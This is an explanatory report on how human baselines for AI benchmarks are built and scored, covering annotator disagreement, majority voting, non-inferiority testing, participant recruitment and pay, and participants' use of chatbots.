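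Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that only half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest were English news translated into Chinese for an earlier competition, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. Two professional translators and three bilingual language researchers ranked the translations with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. The human translation was significantly better on text originally written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly, but not significantly, ahead on text originally written in English.

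*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that combined and extended the two studies, also varied the human translation. The researchers bought a second professional translation from another agency, which had edited it heavily to make the English fluent. The table gives the effect of each change. Higher ranking scores are better, and only the differences between scores matter.

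| What changed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated sentences, then whole articles (Läubli and colleagues, accuracy) | Machine 49.5%, human 41.4%: no significant difference | Machine 37%, human 52%: human better |
| Originally English, then originally Chinese (Toral and colleagues) | Machine 1.06, human 0.77: no significant difference | Machine 1.20, human 1.94: human better |
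| Non-professional graders, then professionals (Toral and colleagues) | Machine 0.94, human 1.32: no significant difference | Machine 1.20, human 2.25: human better |
| First human translation, then the heavily edited one (Läubli and colleagues, accuracy, whole articles) | Machine 37%, human 52%: human better | Machine 41%, human 50%: no significant difference |

When professionals judged accuracy, showing them the whole article overturned the claim of parity. Läubli and colleagues used professional graders and original Chinese text throughout, and they still found no significant difference when the graders saw isolated sentences. The professionals' expertise didn't help them much when the evidence of an error was in another sentence.

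But Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, from crowdworkers who had seen isolated sentences. When they removed the back-translated half and kept only text originally written in Chinese, the human translations came out significantly better, with no change to the graders or format. This appears to conflict with the null result for isolated sentences, which also used original Chinese text. However, that result rests on only 189 judgements, excluding ties, so it may have missed a modest difference. The two studies also gave graders different tasks.

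These studies are small, with four or five graders per comparison and one language pair, but a later, larger test supports them. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system outscored the human translation at an annual translation competition. In 2019, the organisers switched to original source texts and let graders see the surrounding document, and the human translation then scored significantly better than the same system's output.

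The second human translation shows that even a professional baseline needs checking. Editing had removed so much content that graders no longer rated it significantly more accurate than the machine's version. In a sample of 150 sentences, 62 were missing some of the meaning, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine's. Some of Microsoft's human translations were poor as well. The English sentence "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" had been translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English was "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professional graders ranked it below the machine's. Toral and colleagues suspect that the translator was inexperienced or had only lightly corrected a machine translation.

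Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep a name consistent across an article. A system that reads the whole article doesn't necessarily have this weakness, and the dispute doesn't show how well current systems translate.

### What happened when people retook nine benchmarks

The re-annotation by Ying and colleagues is more recent and closer to intent inference. Its 117 participants completed 2,685 trials, on 30 items per benchmark. Their agreement with the gold labels averaged 69.7% but varied widely.

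| Benchmark | Agreement with gold labels | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 300 |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 82% | 285 |
| Irony identification | 73% | 270 |
| Dark humor detection | 73% | 660 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 73% | 210 |
| Moral permissibility | 72% | 330 |
| Social IQA | 68% | 180 |
| Ambiguous story task | 53% | 120 |
| Social support | 45% | 330 |

Dark humor had about 22 ratings per item, Social IQA had six, and the ambiguous stories had four. Four ratings are too few to establish what people in general think about any one story, although the average over 30 stories is more stable.

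An average agreement of 69.7% with the gold labels could come from contested questions or a faulty answer key, which need different repairs. If seven people in ten agree with the label on every item, the questions are contested, but the majority endorses the entire key. If everyone agrees with the same 70% of the labels and rejects the other 30%, the average is the same, but the key is faulty.

Ying and colleagues found that most people disagreed with the "unsupportive" label on a comment about a woman's art, so the label looks wrong. On other items, participants split into two camps, often with high confidence. One irony item reads, "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." It is labeled "ironic", but participants' ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. The insult plays on two senses of "life", and whether that counts as irony depends on how one defines irony. Participants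 may all have understood the writer and still disagreed about the label.

The participants also didn't take the same test as a model would. They gave ratings on sliders from 0 to 100, which the researchers later converted into choices. For items with several options, the highest-rated option counted as the person's answer. For yes-or-no questions, the answer depended on which side of 50 the slider was on. The social support task used one slider split into three bands: unsupportive up to 33, neutral up to 66, and supportive above that.

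Each rule can turn a reasonable rating into a wrong answer. On the item about why Jan searched the house, someone might rate "be safe" at 90 and "was afraid of criminals" at 88, meaning only that both are very likely. The conversion counts this as choosing "be safe", which is wrong according to the key. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, the same person would compare the options directly, and might notice that the question asks why Jan did it and choose "was afraid of criminals". The bands are even harsher. Someone who finds a comment mildly supportive and rates it 60 is counted as answering "neutral", though they might well have clicked "supportive" if shown three buttons.

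The figure for social support therefore partly reflects where the researchers put the cut-offs. The task has three options, so chance would be 33% by the paper's own rule (one divided by the number of options), but the researchers put it at 50% and describe the 45% score as below chance. People did badly when scored against the answer key, but probably not worse than guessing.

None of this makes the original labels more reliable, but it does mean that 69.7% isn't the score the same people would have got on the original multiple-choice tests. That score could have been higher or lower. A developer who wants a human score to compare with a model's multiple-choice score has to give people the multiple-choice test. The sliders are better for finding items that need attention, because they show when someone thinks two answers are almost equally good.

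### Disagreement that more people do not remove

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask more people. This works if the disagreement comes from slips and inattention, which tend to cancel out, but not if people read the item differently.

The best-known evidence concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 annotators judge sentence pairs on a graded scale, collecting about 19,840 judgements. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that they confirmed the disagreements were reproducible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) notes that the pairs came from five popular datasets whose makers had reported high agreement. That high overall agreement had hidden individual items on which people were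 divided.

If a split is reproducible, a larger group will measure it more precisely but won't make it go away. Suppose 60% of readers would take a remark as a request and 40% as a complaint. Three labellers might all say "request", which would make the item look settled, while a hundred would reveal the disagreement. A majority vote gives "request" in both cases, and the benchmark then marks the other 40% of readers as wrong.

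*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examines items where the second sentence adds a small detail that the first doesn't mention. When the detail was "said the report", 97 annotators accepted the inference. When it was "American", 32 did, and when it was "all year round", in a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv, only 7 did. The annotators all understood the sentences but differed over how much a reader may fill in. People have to make the same judgment when they work out what somebody meant by a brief request.

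The same paper reports that annotators can agree on an ambiguous item because one reading comes to mind first. So agreement doesn't prove that an item is clear, and it wouldn't prove that Priya's request about her folder is clear either.

Some disagreement between annotators can be resolved. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined how crowdworkers judged the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. It analyzed 300 annotations, three for each of 100 items, and attributed 31% to inherent ambiguity. Some of the other differences arose because context was missing or because some workers noticed subtle cues that others overlooked. Benchmark builders can supply missing context and train the workers. When an item is inherently ambiguous, they can keep the full distribution of answers or ask the person who wrote the text.

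When readers disagree about what a request means, the writer can confirm which reading was intended. If 60% of readers choose one reading and the writer confirms it, the item has a correct answer and an average human score of 60%, which is a good baseline. The item is worth keeping despite the low agreement, because real requests often divide readers this way. A test limited to items on which everybody agrees would make both people and models look better at reading intent than they are.

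### How well researchers document their human studies

All of these audits depended on a record of what the original researchers did, and often there isn't one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. These people were graders rather than test-takers, so the audit bears on human baselines only indirectly. But a baseline needs the same details, such as who took part, what instructions they were given and how much they were paid.

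The team checked each paper for 20 such details and expected most studies to give 15 or 16, but the median paper gave seven. Most papers stated how many samples people judged (85%) and how many people judged them (77%), most commonly three. Only about half included the instructions, 35% named the recruitment platform, and 29% mentioned payment. No paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how large a study must be to detect a difference of a given size.

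The checking was lenient, since a paper got credit for any mention of a detail, however vague. It was also imperfect, since the assistants who did part of the reading agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions in a trial on five papers. Errors at that rate could shift the individual percentages by several points but could hardly raise the median from seven to fifteen.

Poor records now cause another problem, because researchers increasingly use human judgements to check whether a language model can replace human graders. If nobody knows who the people were or what they were told, a model's agreement with them is hard to interpret.

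AI companies' own reports are uneven too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. It looked only at tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score for it, while Google gave a confidence interval but no human score.

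Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results with experts' scores from other publications to show what the missing baseline would add. The model appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Without those scores, a reader of Google's report could see only that the new model was better than Google's older ones.

Even after this repair, the comparison on the virology test was uneven, because the experts had to identify every correct option and Gemini had only to pick one. Reed and colleagues flag the mismatch and report that o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% on the harder version, although the questions also differed slightly. A gap of that size could make a model look well ahead of experts when it is level with them. The easier version also hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored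 59% on it, but o1 scored only 35% on the harder one.

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish every individual's answers along with the overall human score. Others can then recompute the score with a different rule, or drop the faulty items and see whether the ranking changes. In the translation dispute, for example, Microsoft had released its graders' individual ratings, so Toral and colleagues could remove the back-translated sentences and find that human translations scored higher in the company's own data.

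## How the scoring rule can decide who wins

Suppose five people take a test made of real requests. Each request has two possible meanings, and the requester has said which one was intended. Each person picks the right meaning 80% of the time and a model picks it 88% of the time, so the model beats the average person by eight points. But if the researchers combine the same five people's answers by majority vote, the human baseline can rise to 94.2%, and the model then loses by about six points.

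### Votes and shared mistakes

The vote is right whenever at least three of the five people are right. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake on an item makes nobody else's more likely, the probability of this is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five people are right. Even a majority vote of three people would score 89.6%, enough to beat the model. Condorcet published the general result in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right when the group is huge.

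Real readers don't make mistakes independently. They share a language and habits, and they read the same few words, so one badly phrased request can mislead most of them at once. Suppose that three-quarters of the requests are plain, and each person gets 95% of those right. The rest use office shorthand that outsiders tend to misread, and each person gets only 35% right. Everyone still averages 80%. A majority vote of five people is right on 99.9% of the plain requests but only 24% of the shorthand ones, or 80.8% overall. Voting now adds less than one point instead of 14, and the model beats the panel as well.

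Adding more people would make this panel worse. A vote of 101 people would get nearly all the shorthand wrong and score about 75%, which is lower than its average member's score. So the members' average accuracy isn't enough to work out a panel's score, which also depends on which items each person got wrong.

### The average, the median and the best

The right statistic depends on what the model would replace. If someone is choosing between asking an assistant and asking one colleague, the average colleague is the fair comparison. A vote makes sense when the alternative is a panel, such as three reviewers who decide together whether a message is a threat.

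The median shows how a typical member of the group does, and one careless person hardly affects it. Suppose the five people score 89%, 88%, 87%, 86% and 50%, because the last one clicked at random. The average is still 80%, but the median is 87%, so using the median shrinks the model's lead from eight points to one. But if the person who scored 50% was trying, the median would hide that part of the reference group finds these requests difficult.

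The best individual is the right comparison for a claim that a model outperforms every person tested, but part of any top score is luck. If five people are all 80% accurate, the highest score among them on a 100-item test will average about 85%. With 25 such people, the highest score would average about 88%, level with the model. On a new set of items, the top scorer would probably get around 80%.

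*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, sets its baseline near the middle of the people who succeed. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the designers rank those who finished by how few actions they took. If four or five people finished, the third-placed person's action count is the baseline. This keeps one exceptional player from setting the standard, but it also leaves out everyone who got stuck. The designers describe all the games as 100% solvable by humans, but they required only that at least two of the ten people solve each game completely, so a typical person might fail several of them.

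Scoring rules also affect the model's score. People usually click on an option, whereas a program has to find the model's answer in the text it writes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting one model's answers to school mathematics problems, and the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was a small check on one model and one test, but the change is larger than most of the gaps between people and models that researchers argue about.

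### How much of a score is luck

Every human score would come out slightly differently on another set of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, for a score *s* on *n* right-or-wrong items:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of 3.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about six points each way (1.96 standard errors). SuperGLUE's human score on BoolQ has this much uncertainty. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many items.

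The formula assumes that the items are an independent random sample of all the questions the researchers could have asked. Ten requests from the same person are not independent, because anyone who misreads that person's style will probably miss several of them. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this grouping. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a quick correction for grouped observations, such as cows from the same herd. If there are *b* observations per group and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, the researchers need 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ* times as many observations as they would if the observations were independent. With ten requests from each of 50 people and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 500 requests provide about as much information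 as 179 independent ones.

Errors like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of ±6 points should be between ±10 and ±15.

The test-takers are also a sample. If people's true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of eight points, the average of five people is uncertain by about ±7 points, however many items they answer. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated experiments in which people rate text, and found that three workers and 100 items are often too few to detect a real difference. A simulation that treats all workers as identical can miss this problem. The paper recommends using more workers per item.

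A mixed-effects model, which is a statistical model rather than an AI system, handles both kinds of sampling at once. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_i + u_i + v_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that test-taker *i* gets item *j* right, and $M_i$ is 1 for the AI and 0 for a person. The gap between the AI and people is $\beta_1$. Differences in ability between test-takers are captured by $u_i$, and differences in how easy the items are by $v_j$. The calculation estimates how much test-takers and items vary, and widens the interval around the gap to match. Averaging all the answers would ignore that variation and make the gap look more certain than it is.

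The extra terms matter in practice. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret "if" sentences, some of which convey either more or less than their strict logic. For example, "If you're hungry, there's soup" implies that there is soup whether or not you're hungry. Removing either the participant term or the item term made the statistical model fit significantly worse.

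*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) used the same kind of analysis and treated each run of an AI model as another participant. But repeated runs of one model may resemble each other far more than different people do. The analysis estimates a single spread for runs and people together, so very similar runs can make people look less varied than they are.

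### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

In that study, people beat the AI models in almost every comparison. The two exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper calls the models' accuracy comparable to people's. Hassan and colleagues had used the same reasoning to define parity in translation. But a non-significant result can also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

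If parity means finding no significant difference, small studies make it easier to claim, so a company that wants to announce parity has an incentive to test fewer items. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and a model is right 75% of the time, and each answers 100 separate items. An ordinary significance test would miss this five-point gap in about 86% of such studies.

Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional *p*-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. Researchers in other fields have often overlooked this. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence after a test found no significant difference. More recently, Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed AI model was as good as the original.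 Researchers had not set an acceptable margin of difference in advance for any of them.

In a non-inferiority test, researchers start by assuming that the model is worse than people by at least a chosen margin, here five percentage points. They reject this assumption only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference (the model's score minus the human score) is above −5 points. If they accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is five points worse, the lower end is 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference.

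The sample size follows from how often the test should succeed when the model and the people are in fact equal. For 80% power, it should succeed in 80% of studies. The observed difference will vary around zero, and in 80% of studies it will be higher than 0.842 standard errors below zero. The margin therefore has to cover 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. If both groups are right 80% of the time on *n* independent items each, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2(0.8)(0.2)/n}$, which gives

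$$n = 2(0.8)(0.2)\left(\frac{2.487}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 790$$

So the study needs about 790 items per group. If the model is actually two points worse than people, which is still within the margin, the number rises to about 2,280. For the model that scores 88%, the study would need only about 100 items per group to compare it with the average person, who scores 80%. No number of items would be enough if the comparison were with an independent vote of five, which scores 94.2%, because the true gap is larger than the margin.

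Giving people and the model the same items usually reduces the number of items needed. The number then depends on how often they differ, with one right and the other wrong on the same item. If they differ on 20% of items, about 495 items are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, they differ on 32% of items, and 790 are needed again. The reduction therefore comes from people and the model finding the same items hard. Singh found that compressed models typically differ from their originals on 12% of items, but a person and a model may well differ more often.

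By these figures, the file test described earlier, with 500 requests and a three-point margin, is also probably too small. If one colleague answers each request, and the colleague and the assistant differ on 20% of them, the company would need about 1,370 requests to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good assistant is no more than three points worse.

### Choosing a margin and keeping the comparison honest

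A wide enough margin would let almost any model pass. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests starting from the largest disadvantage that would be acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits. A common rule in medicine also limits the margin to half of a cautious estimate of the established treatment's advantage over a placebo. In a test of intent, the placebo could be a system that never sees the requester's words. If a cautious estimate is that people beat that system by ten points, the margin should be at most five points.

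Axelsson also warns that standards can slip over time. Each new treatment can pass its own trial despite being slightly worse than the one before, until the latest is much worse than the original. The same could happen if developers compared each new model only with the previous one. If the first model scored four points below the human baseline, and the next two each scored four points below the model before, the third would be 12 points below the baseline.

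Carelessness makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas in an ordinary test it makes a real difference harder to find. Suppose a tenth of the test-takers click at random on two-option items. The human average drops from 80% to 77%, so a model at 73% appears to be four points behind instead of seven, which is within the margin. Poor judging can also hide differences. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-ran a 2019 comparison in three translation directions after identifying problems such as limited context and evaluators with limited translation skills. Only one of the claims that machines had matched or beaten human translators held up.

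This is one reason to publish more than a single human score. Cowley and colleagues recommend reporting how much people varied, for instance with a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report a measure of uncertainty on the human baseline.

### Scoring when people disagree

Sometimes no requester's report is available to settle the answer, and the question is only how a remark comes across. Suppose ten readers judge whether "It's a bit hot in here" is a request or a comment, and six choose "request". Researchers can estimate the best possible agreement by leaving out one reader at a time and comparing that reader's answer with the majority of the other nine. The six who chose "request" match the majority and the other four don't, so the leave-one-out agreement is 60%. No system that gives a single answer can agree with more than six of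 these ten people, so 60% is the highest possible score here, even though it sounds poor.

When a reader is scored against the majority answer, it is essential to leave that reader's own answer out of the majority. If three people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, each will agree with the group's majority 75% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it. If each person is compared with only the other two, with ties broken at random, agreement is 50%, as expected from chance.

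Leave-one-out scores can still put people at a disadvantage. Tedeschi and colleagues think the first version of SQuAD, which scored one person's answer against the others', probably underestimated human performance. If a system can match any of three recorded answers but a person can match only the other two, the system has an extra chance to be right. Comparing people in pairs is also misleading. If a large population is split 60–40 over what a remark means, two randomly chosen readers agree only 52% of the time. A system that always gives the more common answer agrees with 60% of readers, but it doesn't necessarily understand the remark better than they do.

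Agreement scores also ignore whether a system recognizes the minority reading. Ying and colleagues suggest two measures for comparing the full spread of a system's answers with people's. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum P \ln(P/Q)$, is large when the system assigns a low probability (*Q*) to an answer people often give (*P*). Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The table applies both to a question with three ordered answers, counting each step along the scale as a distance of 1.

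| | Comment | Hint | Request | Matches majority label | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% | 60% | | | |
| System A | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes | Infinite | 0.60 |
| System B | 25% | 25% | 50% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| System C | 20% | 60% | 20% | No | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| System D | 60% | 20% | 20% | No | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Scoring against the majority label gives systems A and B full marks, even though A never gives an answer that 40% of people chose. KL divergence gives A and B different scores, but it scores C and D as equally wrong. Wasserstein distance is twice as large for D, which mistakes requests for comments, as for C, which mistakes them for hints. Wasserstein distance is the better choice when some mistakes are closer to the truth than others, but it requires a sensible distance between answers, and answers like "delete duplicates" and "reorganize" have no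 natural order.

Both measures need many more people than a majority vote does. Two groups of ten readers from the population in the table would differ by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.3 on average, just by chance. With so few readers, nobody could tell whether system B was less human-like than another group of people. Splitting the human sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves shows how much difference to expect by chance.

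Even a perfect match is limited evidence. A system that answers "request" at random 60% of the time may match a population in which each person answers consistently and is quite sure. Ying and colleagues therefore also recommend checking whether a system can reproduce how a particular person or group answers across related questions.

### Dropping the items that divide people

Benchmark builders often remove items on which people disagree, because disagreement can be a sign of a bad question. Removing them changes the human score as well as the test. Suppose half the items in the test of real requests are clear and half are ambiguous. People find the intended meaning of 95% of the clear requests and 65% of the ambiguous ones, so they again average 80%. The researchers ask five people and keep only the requests on which all five agree.

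About 45% of the requests survive, and the share that are ambiguous falls from half to 14%. The same five people score 99.4% on these requests, mainly because the researchers used those people's answers to choose them. Five new people would score about 91%, which is a fairer estimate but 11 points higher than on the full test. If the model is right on 88% of both kinds of request, it beats people by eight points on the full test but scores three points below the new people on the filtered one.

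Filtering can also favour a model that does well on clear requests and badly on ambiguous ones. In either case, the test no longer covers the requests for which good intent inference matters most. Ying and colleagues argue for keeping ambiguous items, but they distinguish unclear situations from badly worded questions. An item belongs in the test if readers can't tell what Priya wants done with her folder, but the researchers should rewrite it if readers can't tell whether the question is about what she wants or what she ought to want.

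### One correct answer or several

The best argument for a single correct answer is that a requester often has one thing in mind. If Priya wanted subfolders, a system that deletes her files has made a mistake, even if 60% of readers would have done the same. A single answer also lets researchers calculate accuracy and run a non-inferiority test. And a system has to act on one reading of the request, or stop and ask.

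The argument is much weaker when the correct answer is only the one most readers chose. A majority vote doesn't record how large the majority was, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may push models to favour the majority's view over those of smaller groups who read things differently.

For intent inference, the requester's own answer should therefore decide whether a system was right. The spread of readers' answers shows how hard the request was and whether the system was unsure where people were. Requesters would sometimes be happy with more than one outcome, so researchers can ask them which ones before anyone takes the test, then accept any of those from both people and models.

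## Who is recruited, how they are paid and whether they use AI

The examples so far have assumed that people correctly identify what a requester means about 80% of the time. In a real study, that figure can change by several percentage points depending on whom the researchers recruit and how hard those people try. It can also change if some of the answers come from a chatbot.

### Strangers, experts and colleagues

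Crowdworkers are easy to recruit, and they are the right people for some questions, such as how a public remark comes across, because most of its real readers don't know its author either. They are a weak reference group for Priya's request about her folder because they don't know her habits as her colleagues do.

Recruiting experts doesn't fix this, since knowing a subject is different from knowing a person or a workplace. A tax lawyer can understand every term in a client's email without knowing which outcome the client would settle for. At METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. But *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting such times, notes that these people had no context specific to the task. Their times are those of a skilled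 contractor new to the code, and someone who had maintained it for years might need far less.

Even among strangers, some understand a writer better than others, so a model's lead over people can depend on who is recruited. In the emotion study by Li and colleagues, the language models' lead in F1 was 0.08 over readers who resembled the writer and 0.12 over readers who didn't.

Language and culture probably matter more for hints than for plain statements, because a hint relies on shared habits about what people ask for openly. A reader used to people who ask directly may take "It's a bit hot in here" as a comment on the temperature, which is what most people they know would mean by it. So a human score from one language doesn't apply to another. A test translated from English into Spanish needs Spanish-speaking test-takers, and preferably Spanish-speaking requesters, since the translation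 may contain hints that no Spanish speaker would make.

Sometimes there are too few suitable people to test. Priya, for example, may have only two close colleagues. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers leave out a human baseline if they explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgments. This is more honest than testing 200 strangers and reporting their results as human performance on Priya's requests.

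### Paying people to be right

Tedeschi and colleagues suspected that low pay had reduced some of SuperGLUE's human scores, but they did not run an experiment to test this. Psychologists have run such experiments on a task close to intent inference. In *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, Klein and Hodges (2001) had college students watch a video of another student talking about an academic problem and report what that student was thinking and feeling. In this kind of test, the person in the video has already reviewed the recording and reported their own thoughts and feelings, and those reports serve as the gold labels.

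When Klein and Hodges paid $2 for each exact answer and $1 for each partly right one, both men and women became more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. In another experiment, women did better than men only if they had first completed a task about how sympathetic they felt towards the person they were judging. Klein and Hodges concluded that the gap came from motivation rather than ability. A researcher who tested only unpaid volunteers could have recorded a difference between two reference groups that would disappear if they were paid for accuracy.

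Ridinger and McBride (2015), in *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, point out that Klein and Hodges told only the paid students that it was important to try their best, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Ridinger and McBride changed only the sentence of the instructions that offered money. Their 238 students looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose one of four emotions for each. Paying 40 cents per correct answer raised men's scores and lowered women's. Both effects were stronger when the best performer in a group of four won $40 and the others won nothing. If this holds generally, a bonus could raise or lower a human baseline depending on the mix of men and women in the sample. However, the groups were small, and only 18 men were paid per correct answer.

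*Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) tested five ways of motivating people, including money, in a larger set of 11 experiments with 1,369 students. None of the five made people better at interpreting or remembering nonverbal cues such as facial expressions. Motivation did help people recall what someone had said, but those experiments motivated people by warning them about the coming test or urging them to try hard, not by paying them.

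Hall and colleagues suggest that effort helps more with words than with expressions. This would explain why money helped in Klein and Hodges's task, which depends mainly on what the person in the video says. Most tests of intent use written text, so if Hall and colleagues are right, pay should matter for them too. The support for this is indirect, because remembering someone's words is different from working out what they meant.

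Hall and colleagues note that people who lack the relevant knowledge can't make up for it by concentrating. For example, a crowdworker who is paid double still doesn't know that Priya never throws anything away. Trying harder can also make people attend to the wrong cues or second-guess a correct first impression.

These experiments all predate ChatGPT. A bonus for correct answers now gives participants a reason to ask a chatbot as well as to try harder. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that workers on Prolific were more likely to use ChatGPT in studies that paid more and took longer. The researchers didn't set the pay, so ChatGPT use may have been higher because the better-paid studies had harder questions or required more writing.

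Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, varied the length of a survey, expecting tired participants to turn to AI. They paid $15 an hour for both versions. They flagged 8% of 50 people in the five-minute version and 2% of 50 in the ten-minute version for AI use, not a significant difference. But ten minutes is hardly tiring, and someone who answers 300 benchmark questions in one sitting may get careless. Researchers can easily check for this by shuffling the items for each person and comparing accuracy at the start and the end.

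### Screening and survivorship

Researchers often remove participants who seem not to be paying attention. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, a psychology study, 509 online participants had to type the highlighted word "fiSH" with the same capital letters. The researchers excluded the 69 participants (nearly 14%) who got it wrong or left it blank.

Failing a check doesn't prove that someone is careless or a machine. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 checks for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey on their own. They also gave the checks to 211 people in person, so these participants were certainly human, and more than 16% of them failed some of the checks. A study that relied on those checks would exclude many real people from its reference group.

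Screening people with a check that has little to do with the skill being tested, such as copying a word, is reasonable if the claim is about people who are paying attention. Selecting people for the skill itself is harder to defend. On several SuperGLUE tests, only crowdworkers who scored at or above the median in practice answered the real items. If people in the reference group average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of eight points, and researchers keep the better half on a 30-item practice test, the people they keep will average about 85%. That five-point rise is enough to use up the whole margin in the earlier non-inferiority example, and the human score now describes only people who can pass the screen.

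Counting only successful attempts also selects people. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four software engineers typically attempt each of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only.

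METR estimates how long a task takes people by using the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. Suppose two engineers finish a task in one hour and four hours, while two others give up after eight. METR would count this as a two-hour task. It would do the same if all four had succeeded, two in one hour and two in four hours. An AI system that succeeds in half its attempts matches the engineers' success rate in the first case and has half their success rate in the second, but its score is the same. Leaving out failures makes sense for measuring how long tasks take, since a failed attempt doesn't show how long success would have taken. But the resulting task length doesn't reflect how often people succeed, so a time horizon isn't the point at which AI and people perform equally well.

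A test of intent would have the same problem if researchers discarded everyone who answered "I can't tell". If 40% of readers say this and 90% of the rest are right, the human score is 90% among those who chose a meaning but 54% among all readers. A model should have to match the 90% only if it can also skip the requests it finds unclear.

### How often participants use AI

Published estimates of how often participants get help from AI range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies counted and what their methods could detect.

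Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use most directly. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories, then matched the times of their chats with records of 712,930 submissions, each of which was one person's attempt at one study. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used it in at least one submission, but the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

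This method can't detect the use of chatbots other than ChatGPT, which makes the estimate too low, since 76.5% of the donors used at least one of them more than once a month. But every donor was a regular ChatGPT user, compared with about 63% of the Prolific workers the team surveyed, which probably makes the estimate too high. The net effect is unknown.

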